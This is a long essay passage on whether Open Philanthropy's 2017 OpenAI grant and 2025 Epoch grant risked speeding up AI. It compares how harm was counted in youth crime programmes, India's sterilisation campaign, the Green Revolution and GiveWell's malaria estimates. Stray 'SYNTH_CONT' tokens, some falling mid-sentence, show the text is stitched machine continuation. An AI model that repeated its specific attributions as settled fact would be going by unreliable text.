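Hoffman's second post that month was about what OpenAI got from the deal. At the time, people thought OpenAI had $1 billion, so $30 million looked like a surprisingly low price for a board seat. Hoffman argued that OpenAI must therefore be getting something other than money, most obviously Open Philanthropy's public support. In the comments, he argued that either the money was enough to expand a lab that he thought made AI more dangerous, or it was too little to matter and the real benefit to OpenAI was reputation.

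He worried less about people who already followed AI safety than about those who would arrive a year later. They would see that the field's main funder supported OpenAI and that the safety groups it also funded had not objected, and would take this for a consensus. One commenter doubted that OpenAI needed the help, since it had famous founders and could hire anyone it wanted.

This prediction concerned the funder's effect on other people's judgement, and it could have come true even if the grant had not sped up AI at all. Hoffman's *Effective Altruism is self-recommending* compares the funder's wider movement to a three-year-old who covers her own behaviour chart with stickers. The comparison gives outsiders a reason to doubt the funder's account of its own successes, but it doesn't help them predict which grants will do harm.

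### What the grant page left out

On the 2017 grant page, Open Philanthropy discussed its early disagreement with OpenAI about openness. The page lists only three sources: two OpenAI announcements and Alexander's essay. So the staff had read at least one strong criticism of OpenAI and responded to its main point.

They did not respond to the part about competition, and the page includes no discussion of whether the grant might speed up AI or intensify a race. The follow-up plans have the same gap. Staff meant to ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference, whether OpenAI was still a leading lab that was likely to make progress towards transformative AI, and whether its leaders still shared the funder's values. The answer to all three questions could have been yes even if the grant had sped OpenAI up considerably.

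Staff may have considered the danger privately, since a funder might hesitate to publish an estimate of the damage its new partner could do. The renewal question, about whether OpenAI was a positive force, was broad enough to cover acceleration if anyone raised it. But Open Philanthropy published an awkward paragraph about who lived with whom, and could have added one about acceleration. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether staff weighed the danger or overlooked it.

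### The answers for 2017

People had explicitly warned of the danger of a closer race before the grant, but it is harder to judge whether that danger was likely enough to matter. Many machine learning researchers thought the whole subject was science fiction. A commenter on Hoffman's post, who had worked at a machine learning startup, said that colleagues took superintelligence seriously as a distant problem but could not imagine how the models of the time would lead to it. Hoffman thought OpenAI's work probably had little to do with superintelligence.

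That uncertainty reduces the grant's expected benefit as well as its expected harm, so it can't settle which is larger. Suppose somebody in 2017 saw a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and a 50% chance that OpenAI would be central if it came. If the grant would then bring it two weeks closer, the expected acceleration is 0.1 × 0.5 × 14 days, or less than a day. But the board seat would also be most useful in that same 5% of cases, so its benefit has to be discounted too. Open Philanthropy justified the size of the grant by imagining a future in which OpenAI was extraordinarily important, and it should have estimated the harm in that future as well.

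The figures for a first attempt at a forecast were available. One LessWrong reader worked from a guess that OpenAI cost $9 million a year to run, and pointed out that $30 million would pay for about three more years or allow a large expansion. Open Philanthropy knew much more than that reader. It had looked at OpenAI's other funding and said it was comfortable with its own share of the total.

Open Philanthropy could have made a narrower grant, since OpenAI had originally asked for money for safety research. Hoffman suggested that Open Philanthropy could learn about safety research by funding its own. He also thought Karnofsky could have advised OpenAI without becoming a donor, which would have avoided most of the endorsement. All of these options would have been safer, but none came with a vote on OpenAI's board. Whether they were better depends on how much that vote seemed to be worth in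 advance, and a reasonable person could have thought it was worth a lot.

Open Philanthropy could therefore have foreseen the danger of racing and should have weighed it, ideally in public. A funder who weighed it carefully might still have made the grant. The criticism that holds regardless of how OpenAI turned out is about the missing estimate of that danger.

Hoffman's posts show what an outsider could work out within weeks of the announcement, but they can't show that the funder ignored his advice, because he published them afterwards. He also reported discussing OpenAI with many people worried about AI risk and finding nobody who would defend the original plan as their own opinion. Most of the money was still to be paid, so Open Philanthropy had time to reply to him.

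### The 2025 grant to Epoch

A fair assessment of the February 2025 grant has to leave out the launch of Mechanize two months later and what people said about it. Barnett's scepticism about AI risk and OpenAI's role in FrontierMath were already public by February.

The FrontierMath affair made one kind of harm easy to identify, because it showed that a frontier lab would pay for Epoch's work and get access to most of it. A funder worried about capabilities had good reason to ask what other work Epoch might do for labs. It is much less clear that such work would speed up AI enough to matter.

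The founding of Mechanize was harder to foresee. The general possibility was familiar, because Anthropic's founders had earlier left OpenAI, which Open Philanthropy had also funded, to start an AI company. But Barnett's doubt that AI would escape human control was weak evidence that he would do the same, since many people share that doubt and very few of them start companies to automate all work. A funder that treated such doubts as a warning sign would have turned away many harmless researchers to avoid funding one founder. Declining the grant in February also might not have stopped the company, which its founders announced in April.

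### Why old warnings look better than they were

Anyone who searches today for early warnings about OpenAI will find Hoffman's. Few people search for warnings about Vicarious, which also wanted to build human-level AI, because it never became important enough for people to look for someone to blame. Suppose a critic predicts disaster for each of a funder's 100 grants, and five turn out badly. Someone who looks up only those five will find that the critic was right every time, even though the critic was right about only 5% of the grants. A funder who had heeded the warnings would have made none of them.

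People also forget the parts of a warning that turned out to be wrong. Hoffman suspected that attention to OpenAI would make it harder for organisations working on long-run AI safety to raise money. Open Philanthropy's spending on the field has grown enormously, although some kinds of research may have found it harder to get funding. Readers who quote him on the arms race rarely mention this prediction, or that he thought the arms race was the less likely of his two scenarios. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the attack on Pearl Harbor, on the same problem. She wrote that a signal is always "crystal clear" after the event but is obscure and has conflicting meanings beforehand.

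People can't reliably correct this mistake by recalling what they predicted, because they misremember that too. In another study that Fischhoff describes, people estimated the chances of events such as a meeting with Chairman Mao just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher chances than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower chances to the rest. Karnofsky's or Hoffman's recollections today of what they expected in 2017 would be unreliable for the same reason, however honest they are.

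Researchers could catch the error in the Nixon study only because they had the original answers on paper. A funder can keep a similar record for its grants by writing down forecasts of harm that can be checked later. Nobody will ever observe how much a grant sped up or delayed the arrival of powerful AI, but in 2017 Open Philanthropy and its critics could each have recorded the chance that OpenAI would take money from investors within three years, or that it would stop publishing its main results.

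A single forecast would prove little, since events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. Fifty forecasts would be more useful. If a funder estimated that each of fifty grants had a 10% chance of causing a particular kind of harm, it should expect about five to do so. If fifteen did, bad luck would be a very unlikely explanation, and the funder would know it had been underestimating the danger. If only one did, the funder's critics would have to explain why so many of their warnings had been wrong.

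## How harm is counted in other philanthropy

Philanthropists have harmed people they meant to help, and in a few cases researchers have measured how much. The best measurements come from programmes for children and teenagers, because researchers could compare participants with similar young people who did not take part. The evidence is less clear for foundations that tried to change whole countries, and AI grants are more like those efforts.

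### Two programmes to prevent crime

*Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022) dates the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, an experiment in preventing delinquency, to 1935. Richard Cabot, a Harvard physician, hoped that a steady adult friend could prevent crime among boys aged 5 to 13 from working-class parts of two Massachusetts cities. *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality 72 Years* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) reports that psychologists matched 650 boys into pairs on 142 variables, such as health, aggressiveness and discipline at home, and that a coin toss decided which boy in each pair got a counsellor. The counsellors visited about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. They tutored the boys, took them on trips, encouraged them to go to summer camp and advised their families. Wartime shortages cut the study to 253 pairs in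 1942.

Researchers who followed up the boys in 1948 and 1956 found no effect on crime, so a funder would have recorded the program as having no effect. Then the criminologist Joan McCord traced nearly all of the men in the 1970s and reported in 1978 that the treated group had done worse. The treated men were more likely to show signs of alcoholism or mental illness, to have died before 35, and to have committed a second crime if they had committed one, according to Northeastern University's *Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study*. *Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program* combines the worst outcomes, which were conviction for a serious crime, early death, and a diagnosis of alcoholism, schizophrenia or manic depression. At least one of these had happened to 42% of the treated men and 32% of the others, a difference of about 25 men.

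Nobody knows why, but the leading hypothesis is that the boys picked up bad behaviour from one another. The result has some weaknesses. Zimmerman, Welsh and Zane point out that when McCord could not find one man in a pair, she kept the other in her analysis, which loses part of the advantage of matching. By chance, the treated group also had more boys whose fathers were absent (31% against 23%).

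One of the harms has since become doubtful. Welsh and colleagues searched death records up to the end of 2017 and could account for both men in 235 of the pairs. In those pairs, 220 treated men and 210 untreated men had died, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They did not re-examine drinking or crime, so those findings stand. Over more than 70 years, the assessment of the programme went from no effect to clearly harmful to something in between.

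Scared Straight was much cheaper and much more popular. In the 1970s, prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey began aggressively describing prison life to visiting teenagers, often with exaggerated stories of rape and murder. A 1979 television documentary reported that 16 of 17 delinquents had stayed out of trouble for three months after a visit, and over 30 jurisdictions copied the program.

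*Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) gathered nine trials of such visits, with 946 participants. In the New Jersey trial, 41% of the teenagers who visited committed a new offence within six months, against 11% of those who stayed at home. The other 89% of those who stayed at home committed no new offence without any programme, which shows what was wrong with the documentary.

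The New Jersey trial was also flawed, since three of the eleven agencies did not assign their cases properly. But when Petrosino and colleagues pooled the seven trials with usable figures, prison visits multiplied the odds of offending by about 1.7. If 20% of a group would have offended anyway, about 30% would offend after the visits. Leaving out New Jersey lowers the multiplier to 1.47, which is still unlikely to be due to chance. In *'Scared Straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency*, Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2022) also left out a second trial that had lost many participants, and got 1.68.

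People involved in the programmes did not notice the harm. In Illinois, the parents, teachers and teenagers who answered surveys all supported the prison visits, although teenagers who went were slightly more likely to have later dealings with the police than those who didn't. Michigan officials had run a trial in 1967 in which 43% of those who visited reoffended, compared with 17% of those who didn't, but their report hardly discussed the result. In 2003, a year after Petrosino and colleagues first published their review, Illinois passed a law requiring Chicago's schools to set up a prison tour programme.

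### Foundations and population control in India

Prakash writes in *The Emergency Package* that by the mid-1960s the Ford Foundation had a larger presence in India than any foreign foundation had in any other country. Population growth was one of its main concerns there. An employee of the Population Council, which the Rockefeller family had founded, remarked that India's government did whatever Ford said. The India Forum's *Planning the Family, Planning the Nation* reports that money from American philanthropists helped India's Department of Family Planning flourish, and that Ford attached conditions to its help, including a national programme of population control.

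The foundations were worried about hunger as well as population growth, and *Towards global equilibrium* (2011) rejects the idea that they were simply tools of American Cold War strategy. The Rockefeller Archive Center's *Rockefeller Philanthropy and Population-Related Fields* explains that people partly attributed this growth to the success of earlier public health work, much of which the Rockefeller Foundation had supported.

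Indian officials set numerical targets for contraception, and paid the people who accepted it and those who recruited them. In June 1975 the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, suspended civil liberties in what Indians call the Emergency. In April 1976 her government began a mass sterilisation campaign aimed at men with two or more children. The campaign used incentives, threats and force, and public anger helped drive her from office in 1977, according to EBSCO. By then doctors had sterilised millions of people. People whom health workers had deceived or coerced may also have later refused vaccines from them, which would add to the harm, but this is only a hypothesis.

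Historians disagree about what drove the campaign. *Storming the Citadels of Poverty* traces it to Gandhi's own push against poverty, for which family planning looked like a technical fix. This is a good reason not to blame the foundations for the coercion. But the same article explains that the campaign gained support because population control was already accepted as a precondition for economic growth. The foundations had spent about two decades promoting that view, although some Indians had held it since the 1930s. The foundations probably made the campaign easier to launch without ever asking for it. It is as hard to say how much smaller the campaign would have been without their money as it is to say how much slower OpenAI would have been without Open Philanthropy's.

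A funder that judged the programme by births prevented would have counted every forced operation as a success. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *Women's Rights in the Population Field*, Ford only began to move away from this kind of work in the late 1980s, about a decade after the Emergency ended.

### The costs of the Green Revolution

Coefficient Giving cites the Green Revolution, which reached India in the 1960s with the Rockefeller Foundation's new seeds, as one of its models of major philanthropic success. It mentions the billion lives the Green Revolution is credited with saving but not any harms.

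The Green Revolution also did some harm. The new wheat and rice grew best with plenty of water and fertiliser, so farmers who could already afford both tended to gain first. In Punjab, farmers have pumped out groundwater faster than rain replaces it, and fertilisers and pesticides have polluted rivers and wells. These harms are far smaller than the benefit of saving a billion lives, as the famous estimate has it, or even a hundred million. The Green Revolution therefore counts as a success by almost any method.

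Recording the harms would still have been useful, because a funder planning a similar programme elsewhere would want to know about the groundwater before choosing which crops to support. The people harmed were also different from those who benefited. A farmer whose well runs dry today may be the grandchild of someone the new wheat saved, or may have no connection to anyone it saved.

### Working rules for counting harm

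GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded, enters harms in the same sum as benefits. GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) assesses a programme that gives young children malaria medicine every month during the worst season for the disease. The estimate for Burkina Faso includes these deductions:

| Effect | Change in estimated value |
|---|---|
| Serious side effects | −1% |
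| Drug resistance | −4% |
| Money reaches areas with less malaria | −15% |
| Other funders spend less on the programme | −43% |

The first line uses a deliberately pessimistic calculation. GiveWell thinks the medicine probably kills 0 to 3 of every 100,000 children treated and saves 213.

The last line is much larger, but it isn't a health harm. GiveWell thought there was a 50% chance that other funders would have paid for the medicine. In that case, its own money would only have freed theirs for work about one-seventh as valuable, so the expected loss is 0.5 × (1 − 1/7), or 43%. After all the deductions, GiveWell still rates the programme 18 times as cost-effective as handing out cash.

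The 4% figure for drug resistance is the least convincing. It covers only existing resistance, although GiveWell expects mass treatment to make malaria parasites more resistant, and nobody there had reviewed the data since 2020. So the harm that GiveWell counts least well is one that builds up slowly and falls on people outside the programme, as the harm from speeding up AI would. GiveWell also admits that it has seldom checked whether its predictions came true.

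Sanjay Joshi, of the charity analysts SoGive, found a more general problem in GiveWell's smaller adjustments. When GiveWell lacks evidence about a side effect, it effectively assumes the effect is zero. This is cautious if the side effect is good, but generous to the charity if it is bad. Suppose two charities each do 100 units of good and 10 units of harm, but only the first studies and reports its harm. The first scores 90 and the second 100, so the second benefits from not studying its harm. A rough guess of −10 for both, with a wide range around it, would be fairer than a zero for either.

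Drug trials track harms separately from benefits. Doctors record illnesses and injuries that follow the treatment, whether or not they think the drug caused them, and sponsors must report serious unexpected reactions to regulators within days. GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2017) quotes a review of malaria medicines that lists the two separately. Children who took the most-studied combination were 2.78 times as likely to vomit. None of the six trials, with a total of 9,533 participants, reported a serious reaction to the drugs. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a rare one. If half of the participants took the medicine, there was about a 9% chance that a reaction affecting one child in 2,000 would not have appeared in any of the trials.

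In many large trials, an independent committee also checks the results while the trial is running. Suppose 1,000 patients take a new drug and 1,000 take a placebo, and halfway through, 30 patients on the drug and 15 on the placebo have died. If the drug made no difference, a split at least that bad for the drug would happen only about 2% of the time. The committee may stop the trial at that point. Committees often require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than to stop it because the drug works.

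The trial's designers write the stopping rule beforehand, partly because repeated checking causes false alarms. A committee that checked five times, each time using a threshold that chance alone would cross 5% of the time, would raise at least one false alarm in about 14% of trials. Writing the rule early also makes it harder for people who have spent years on a drug to explain away deaths.

Donor governments have a broader standard for foreign aid. The Development Assistance Committee of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, tells evaluators to look for a project's significant effects, positive or negative, intended or not. An evaluator who applied this to India's family planning programme would have had to report the forced sterilisations as well as the birth rate. The standard doesn't specify how to weigh such harms against the benefits, and private foundations don't have to follow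 it.

### Three ways to add up the result

Suppose a funder can afford only one of two health programmes. The first prevents 100 deaths but causes 10 others. The second prevents 85 and causes none.

| | First programme | Second programme |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 100 | 85 |
| Deaths caused | 10 | 0 |
| Net total | 90 | 85 |
| Net total if a caused death counts double | 80 | 85 |

A funder that uses one net total picks the first programme. This method assumes that a death is equally bad whoever dies and whatever the cause, which is roughly the utilitarian view. Its great advantage is that it counts the five extra survivors, who would die if the funder refused to cause any deaths.

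A funder that reports benefits and harms in separate columns makes fewer assumptions about how to weigh them. Readers who think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one can apply their own weight, and at double weight the second programme comes out ahead. GiveWell gave on its front page the number of lives it thought it had saved, and Wenar (2024) argued in *The Deaths of Effective Altruism* that an honest page would also give the number of deaths it thought it had caused. GiveWell replied that its research already takes side effects into account. One defender thought readers would take such a figure to mean that the charities were killing people directly. That is a fair concern about a front page, but a weak reason to leave the figure out of a detailed report.

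The third method sets a limit on harm that no benefit can justify exceeding. It assumes, as many non-utilitarian philosophers believe, that people have a right not to be harmed for the sake of others. Under a limit of zero deaths, the second programme would be preferred even if the first prevented a thousand deaths. Taken literally, the rule would forbid almost everything, since even a lorry delivering malaria medicine might run somebody over. A workable limit has to allow small risks or forbid only certain methods, such as force.

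A post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre discusses how this applies to aid. The philosopher Peter Singer compares giving to charity with rescuing a drowning child from a pond, which endangers nobody else. Wenar objects that real aid carries risks for other poor people. The post accepts this but quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's reply that the risks vary. Beckstead says aid to a region full of corrupt warlords may well cross a moral line, while technical advice to a programme to deworm children in India probably doesn't.

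### People who did not agree to the risk

The malaria medicine does well by all three methods, because the same child bears the risk and gets the benefit. Before treatment, each child has at most about a 3 in 100,000 chance of dying from the medicine and a 213 in 100,000 chance of being saved by it. Parents who don't like those odds can refuse the medicine.

The men in India could not always refuse, and the benefits were supposed to go mostly to other people. One advocate of coercion, whom Prakash quotes, admitted "an element of inhumanity" but compared the campaign to a surgeon's knife that hurts for a while and brings health. Surgery is acceptable, however, because the patient usually agrees to it and is the one who gets better.

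An AI grant that went wrong would put nearly everybody at risk, and almost none of them have any say in it. A farmer in Peru, for example, could not have refused the OpenAI grant. If the grant lowered the overall chance of catastrophe, she benefited without being asked, much as a child too young to understand benefits from malaria medicine. If it raised the chance, a few people in San Francisco endangered her in pursuit of influence they didn't get. Judging which happened depends on estimates that those same people made. People who can't refuse a risk should at least be able to dispute it, which is a reason for a funder to publish its estimate of the harm even if it judges grants by their net effect.

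### What carries over to AI grants

An AI funder could adopt several of these habits fairly easily. It could include a guess for acceleration in every estimate where that harm is plausible, so that an unexamined harm never counts as zero. It could deduct for other donors who would have funded the work anyway, as GiveWell does, and apply the same deduction to the harm. It could also give little weight to the enthusiasm of grantees and colleagues, since Scared Straight's supporters were just as enthusiastic.

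A comparison group is much harder to copy. Cabot had 253 boys with a counsellor and 253 without. With only 50 in each group, a difference between 42% and 32% would have been easy to attribute to chance. Open Philanthropy's grant went to a single organisation, OpenAI, and nobody can observe how the years since 2017 would have gone without the grant.

Having more labs to compare would not solve the problem, because labs react to each other. Suppose a funder gave money to five labs chosen at random from ten. If those five then released better models, the other five would hurry to keep up, and the funder would see all ten moving at about the same speed. It might conclude that the grants had no effect when they had sped up every lab. A drug trial avoids this because one patient's pills don't usually change another patient's health. Training programmes are a partial exception, since a funder can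 compare the people it accepts with those who narrowly missed a place.

Stopping rules only partly apply to AI safety grants. A funder that pays in yearly instalments can withhold the next one, but it can't undo discoveries or hires a lab has already made. A trial committee can also count deaths while there is still time to save the remaining patients. The worst harm from AI might happen only once, without a smaller number of deaths first as a warning. The funder would have to watch for other signs, such as a lab releasing models faster than it had promised or a rival cutting its safety tests in response. These signs can mislead, as the falling birth rate did in India.

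The choice between the three methods matters more when the estimates are this rough. The OpenAI grant most likely brought powerful AI closer by a few days to a few weeks, but under the worst-case assumptions it could have done so by four or five months. A net total reduces that range to an average. A separate column for harm would show the whole range, and a funder with a limit on harm would have to decide whether it could accept five months.

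## What Open Philanthropy has said about these grants

Open Philanthropy's staff know things about the OpenAI grant that outsiders can only guess, such as how much harm they expected in 2017 and what Karnofsky argued for on the board. Open Philanthropy explained the grant at some length when announcing it, but most of its statements since then have come from individuals answering questions.

### The reviews planned in 2017

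Open Philanthropy wrote about its grant to OpenAI in March 2017 largely because of the grant's size and unusual structure. It expected both organizations to publish more as their views developed, but it did not promise to publish its yearly reviews or the deeper review it planned for the end of the grant.

None of these reviews seems to be public. Open Philanthropy keeps a list of 28 notable writings on how it chooses causes and makes grants, and none reviews a single AI grant. One reader of the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether Karnofsky had written about what he thought of the grant five years later, and another replied with an extract from a podcast.

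The deeper review was due in 2020, when staff would consider renewing the grant. They may have skipped it if they had already ruled out a second grant, for instance because OpenAI had begun to take money from investors. If they did write it, it would be more useful now than anything they could write today, because they would have known that OpenAI had set up a company but not about ChatGPT or the race that followed.

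### Karnofsky's verdict

In Patel's podcast *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Patel asked Karnofsky how he thought about the risk that his giving might do harm, and mentioned OpenAI as an example. Karnofsky said he did not accept that OpenAI was a negative force, though he called the question "highly debatable". He added that the grant was a separate matter from OpenAI's overall effect, because much of the grant's purpose was to take part in the lab's early decisions.

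Karnofsky's verdict on the grant itself is unclear. In Patel's posted transcript, and in an older copy of it, he says he does not look back on the grant as "one of the better grants we've made, not one of the worse ones". He probably meant that it was one of the better ones. He had just called the board role important, and he went on to say "But certainly we've done a lot of things" that had not worked out, which makes most sense after praise. He could also have meant that the grant was neither among the best nor the worst. A forum reader who saw the whole answer thought Karnofsky was very uncertain whether the grant's effect had been good or bad.

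Karnofsky addressed the danger that the 2017 page had left out, agreeing that faster progress in AI is bad, other things being equal. But he gave no estimate of how much the grant had contributed to faster progress, and did not say whether staff had made one in 2017.

He also thought it would be "irresponsible and uncooperative" for the funder to enter a field on a mistaken theory when a little more research would have exposed the mistake. Before a big decision, he said, staff often tried to learn everything they could about the possible harms, until further work stopped being worthwhile. If they still expected more good than harm, they would generally go ahead. This standard is sensible, and stricter than critics usually give the funder credit for. To show that the OpenAI grant met it, the funder would have to publish some of the research it did beforehand.

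Karnofsky's opinion of the grant may have changed since this interview. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky* (2023) came out on January 3 but seems to have been recorded some weeks earlier. In it, Karnofsky mentioned Bankman-Fried as one of several billionaires who wanted to do as much good as possible, which he is unlikely to have done after FTX collapsed in November 2022. So he probably gave his verdict before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month, and certainly before the board's failed attempt to remove Altman.

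In July 2025, by then at Anthropic, he was gloomier about AI work in general. He told 80,000 Hours that it was a terrible cause for anyone who wanted to be sure of doing no harm, and that he had to live with the possibility that his own overall impact would be negative. These remarks apply equally to every project in the field, so they don't help anyone decide whether the OpenAI grant was worse than the others.

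### What Moskovitz and the staff have added

Moskovitz gave the most specific public account of Karnofsky's work on the board, in the same forum discussion where he argued that OpenAI would have found other money. He wrote that Karnofsky "was holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. He wasn't sure what anyone could legally make public, and pointed out that it is hard to show how much difference one director makes.

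That is plausible, but it describes what Karnofsky tried to do in his four years as a director, without showing that he changed any decisions.

Another participant remembered Ajeya Cotra, who led the funder's work on technical AI safety, saying that the grant had led to positive changes and that she did not think it was a bad decision in retrospect. She reportedly added that a non-disclosure agreement prevented her from describing the changes. This is one person's memory of a remark, so it deserves little weight. If the account is accurate, though, staff believe they can name the "concrete differences" they were supposed to look for according to the 2017 page, and outsiders have underrated the seat because they can't see those differences.

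### The grant that Berger regretted

Open Philanthropy has admitted to a harmful mistake over another grant. It had helped the charity Effective Ventures buy Wytham Abbey, a building in Oxford, for conferences and retreats. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Open Philanthropy's chief executive explained that the proposal came when Bankman-Fried's FTX was promising huge sums to the same causes, which made money seem plentiful (Berger, 2024). After FTX collapsed, the abbey no longer looked like good value, and Open Philanthropy asked Effective Ventures to sell it.

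Berger did not think this was a serious failure in itself. He argued that if all of a funder's grants still looked good after the money expected in its field fell by half, the funder would have been spending too cautiously. But he regretted his own decision not to object. He had seen no major risk to Open Philanthropy, and had not realised that a so-called effective altruist castle would embarrass "many people and organizations who had nothing to do with the decision".

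Critics want to hear something close to this about OpenAI. Berger named a grant, accepted personal responsibility and took damage to outsiders into account. He also said he would set a higher bar for grants that might look extravagant and harm other people as a result. The admission did him no obvious harm, and one forum reader called the letter one of the most honest things the funder had published.

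The same letter mentions ChatGPT but not OpenAI, although it reviews 2023 and appeared four months after Altman's return. Berger took some credit for the funder's effect on AI policy, writing that without its work fewer experienced people would have been ready to help and governments would have acted more slowly. He did not ask whether AI would have advanced more slowly without the funder's money. He welcomed "hard questions" about the funder's role, but he was responding to people who thought it had too much influence over policy, not to the accusation that its grants had sped up AI.

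His other two lessons were that the funder had been too slow to fight lead poisoning and too slow to hire staff for work on catastrophic risks. Each decision to wait for more information about lead had seemed reasonable, but together they caused a long delay. Both are good lessons, but they are reasons for the funder to move faster, while a lesson about accidentally speeding up AI would probably have been a reason to be more careful.

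There are some innocent explanations for the difference. The damage from the abbey was visible in the newspapers, whereas people still disagree about whether the OpenAI grant did any. Berger was co-chief executive when the funder approved the abbey, but he was not in charge of the organisation in 2017. The funder may also believe that the OpenAI grant was good. It is fair to ask for its reasons, but it would be wrong to demand regret from people who don't feel any.

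### The successes and failures on the current page

Coefficient Giving's page on hits-based giving gives three examples of success. One is a 2017 grant, made the same year as OpenAI's, to David Baker's laboratory, whose work using machine learning to design proteins helped earn him a Nobel Prize. The others are campaigns to allow more housing and to free hens from cages. The page also lists three disappointments, in gene drives, pandemic policy and science, but the only harmful grant it describes is the hypothetical advocacy campaign.

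None of the six examples of successes and failures is an AI safety grant, though six examples on a short introductory page are limited evidence. The OpenAI grant would be an awkward choice for either group, which is partly why it would illustrate the method better than another malaria project. It also seems old enough to judge, since Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that the funder's early grants had existed long enough to show material signs of their impact.

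Neither Epoch nor Mechanize appears on this page or on the list of notable writings. Berger mentioned Epoch in his 2024 letter as evidence that the funder supports people who disagree. Researchers at Epoch expected spending on computing power to keep rising steeply, while a researcher at another grantee, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought it might soon level off. Berger wrote the letter before the dispute over FrontierMath and a year before Mechanize.

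### Reasons for saying little

Directors normally have to keep a board's discussions private, and Karnofsky or his colleagues may have signed agreements that go further. These duties are a good reason not to publish what he said about Altman or the 2019 company, but they hardly justify withholding the funder's own forecasts and reviews, since the funder could remove any OpenAI secrets from them.

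Musk's lawsuit gave Open Philanthropy another reason to be careful, since either side could have quoted a candid review in court. That risk is smaller now that the jury has rejected the suit. Several former directors have also described the board under oath, so some of the once confidential information is now public.

A funder that publishes criticism of a small grantee may also drive away the grantee's other donors and make future grantees more likely to hide their problems. These risks apply to Epoch, which still needs donations, but hardly to OpenAI, which stopped depending on donors years ago.

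The people who know most about the OpenAI grant now have conflicts of interest. Karnofsky works for OpenAI's main rival, and Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Readers would have trouble taking either man's account at face value, even if it were honest.

Open Philanthropy's summary of an earlier post says that trying to be highly transparent taught it why so few big foundations are. Its staff do talk to critics. One forum user who logged 42 attempts to contact them privately had received replies to 22 by April 2024, which seems fairly good for a large funder. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving started a Substack newsletter as a "front page" for its staff's thinking, which would be an obvious place to publish a review.

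A funder's silence about a grant is more suspicious when the funder is free to speak. Suppose half of a funder's private reviews are favourable, and it publishes 80% of the favourable ones and 30% of the others. If it publishes nothing about a grant, the chance that the review was unfavourable rises from 50% to 78%. But if legal restrictions block publication of nine out of ten reviews, whatever they conclude, silence raises the chance only to 51%. So outsiders can infer almost nothing about how Karnofsky's work on the board went from the silence about it. The silence about what staff expected in 2017 is more suspicious, because the funder could probably discuss those expectations.

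### What an adequate review would contain

A review of the OpenAI grant that could change a sceptic's mind, or a supporter's, would include:

- what staff wrote before the grant about speeding up AI or intensifying a race, or an admission that they wrote nothing
- the strongest objections that anyone raised at the time, and how staff answered them
- the date of each payment, and what the funder knew about OpenAI's other sources of money
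- the findings of the yearly reviews, and the reasons for any decision about renewal
- what Karnofsky tried to change at OpenAI, and what he thought of the plan for a company
- separate ranges for the good and the harm, each compared with what would probably have happened without the grant
- what the funder has done differently as a result

The dates would be easy to provide. They would show whether Open Philanthropy was the unnamed donor that paid OpenAI $20 million in 2018, and so how much OpenAI depended on Open Philanthropy when cash was short.

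Karnofsky's work on the board would be the hardest part to publish, but publishing only totals might give readers enough information without breaking a confidence. For example, if he had pressed for twelve changes and OpenAI had made five, including three it would probably have made anyway, the funder would have paid $30 million for two changes. Readers could judge whether that was a good price if they knew roughly how important the changes were, even without knowing what they were.

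The reviewers should also decide in advance what would count as a bad result. The funder's 2017 follow-up questions are too lenient for this because none of them mentioned speeding up AI. A better test would be whether the reviewers can name any important decision that the seat changed, and whether its benefit plausibly exceeds the middle of their estimated range of harm.

Someone without ties to OpenAI, Anthropic or the original decision should write the review, without assigning blame and using documents from the time wherever possible. If the review cost $300,000, that would equal 1% of the grant.

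The grant to Epoch would need only a short review. The useful questions are whether Open Philanthropy's staff asked about Epoch's work for OpenAI before approving the February 2025 grant, how much of Epoch's research they expected AI labs to use, and whether they thought that use would speed up AI development. Open Philanthropy could answer these without judging the people who left Epoch to start Mechanize or revealing anything that would scare off Epoch's other donors.

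## Vetting and grant conditions that could limit the harm

A funder has the most control over a grant before paying, when it can turn the proposal down, fund only part of it, or write conditions into the agreement. Most of these tools existed in 2017, though some would have made little difference to OpenAI or Epoch.

### Screening for harm

In 2023 Open Philanthropy checked whether one of its own programmes might speed up AI, a danger that critics say it overlooks. Cotra wanted to pay researchers to measure what large language models could do in real work. She expected this to speed up AI, because good measurements can attract investors and help developers improve their models, but she thought the benefits were larger. To avoid the unilateralist's curse, she surveyed 47 experienced people in AI safety, as she explains in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study LLM capabilities*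 (an RFP is a request for proposals).

Thirty people replied. Eleven thought the programme would do more good than harm, 14 leaned that way, four had no idea and one leaned against. Even if all 17 people who didn't reply were opposed, a narrow majority (25 of 47) would still have been in favour. The respondents included Bostrom, who had helped write the paper on the curse; Cotra's husband, Christiano; her colleague Muehlhauser; and Kaplan of Anthropic, a company that could benefit from better measurements. Cotra had tried to include every major school of thought, but a funder that chooses its own reviewers can easily end up with people sympathetic to it.

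Oliver Habryka thought that adjusting existing models for less than about $1 million was probably fine, but that spending $5 million to train frontier models on many different games would be bad. A funder could turn this view into a spending limit.

The benchmark part of the programme closed in July 2024 after making $25 million in grants, according to Open Philanthropy. Two of the grants went to professors who were also developing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. One of the professors, at Carnegie Mellon University, had co-founded a company that makes an open-source agent for writing software. Staff had said beforehand that researchers would have to build capable agents to find out what models could do, but that most of the effort would go into measurement. That is a reasonable answer, but it shows why someone has to check each grant as well as approve the whole programme.

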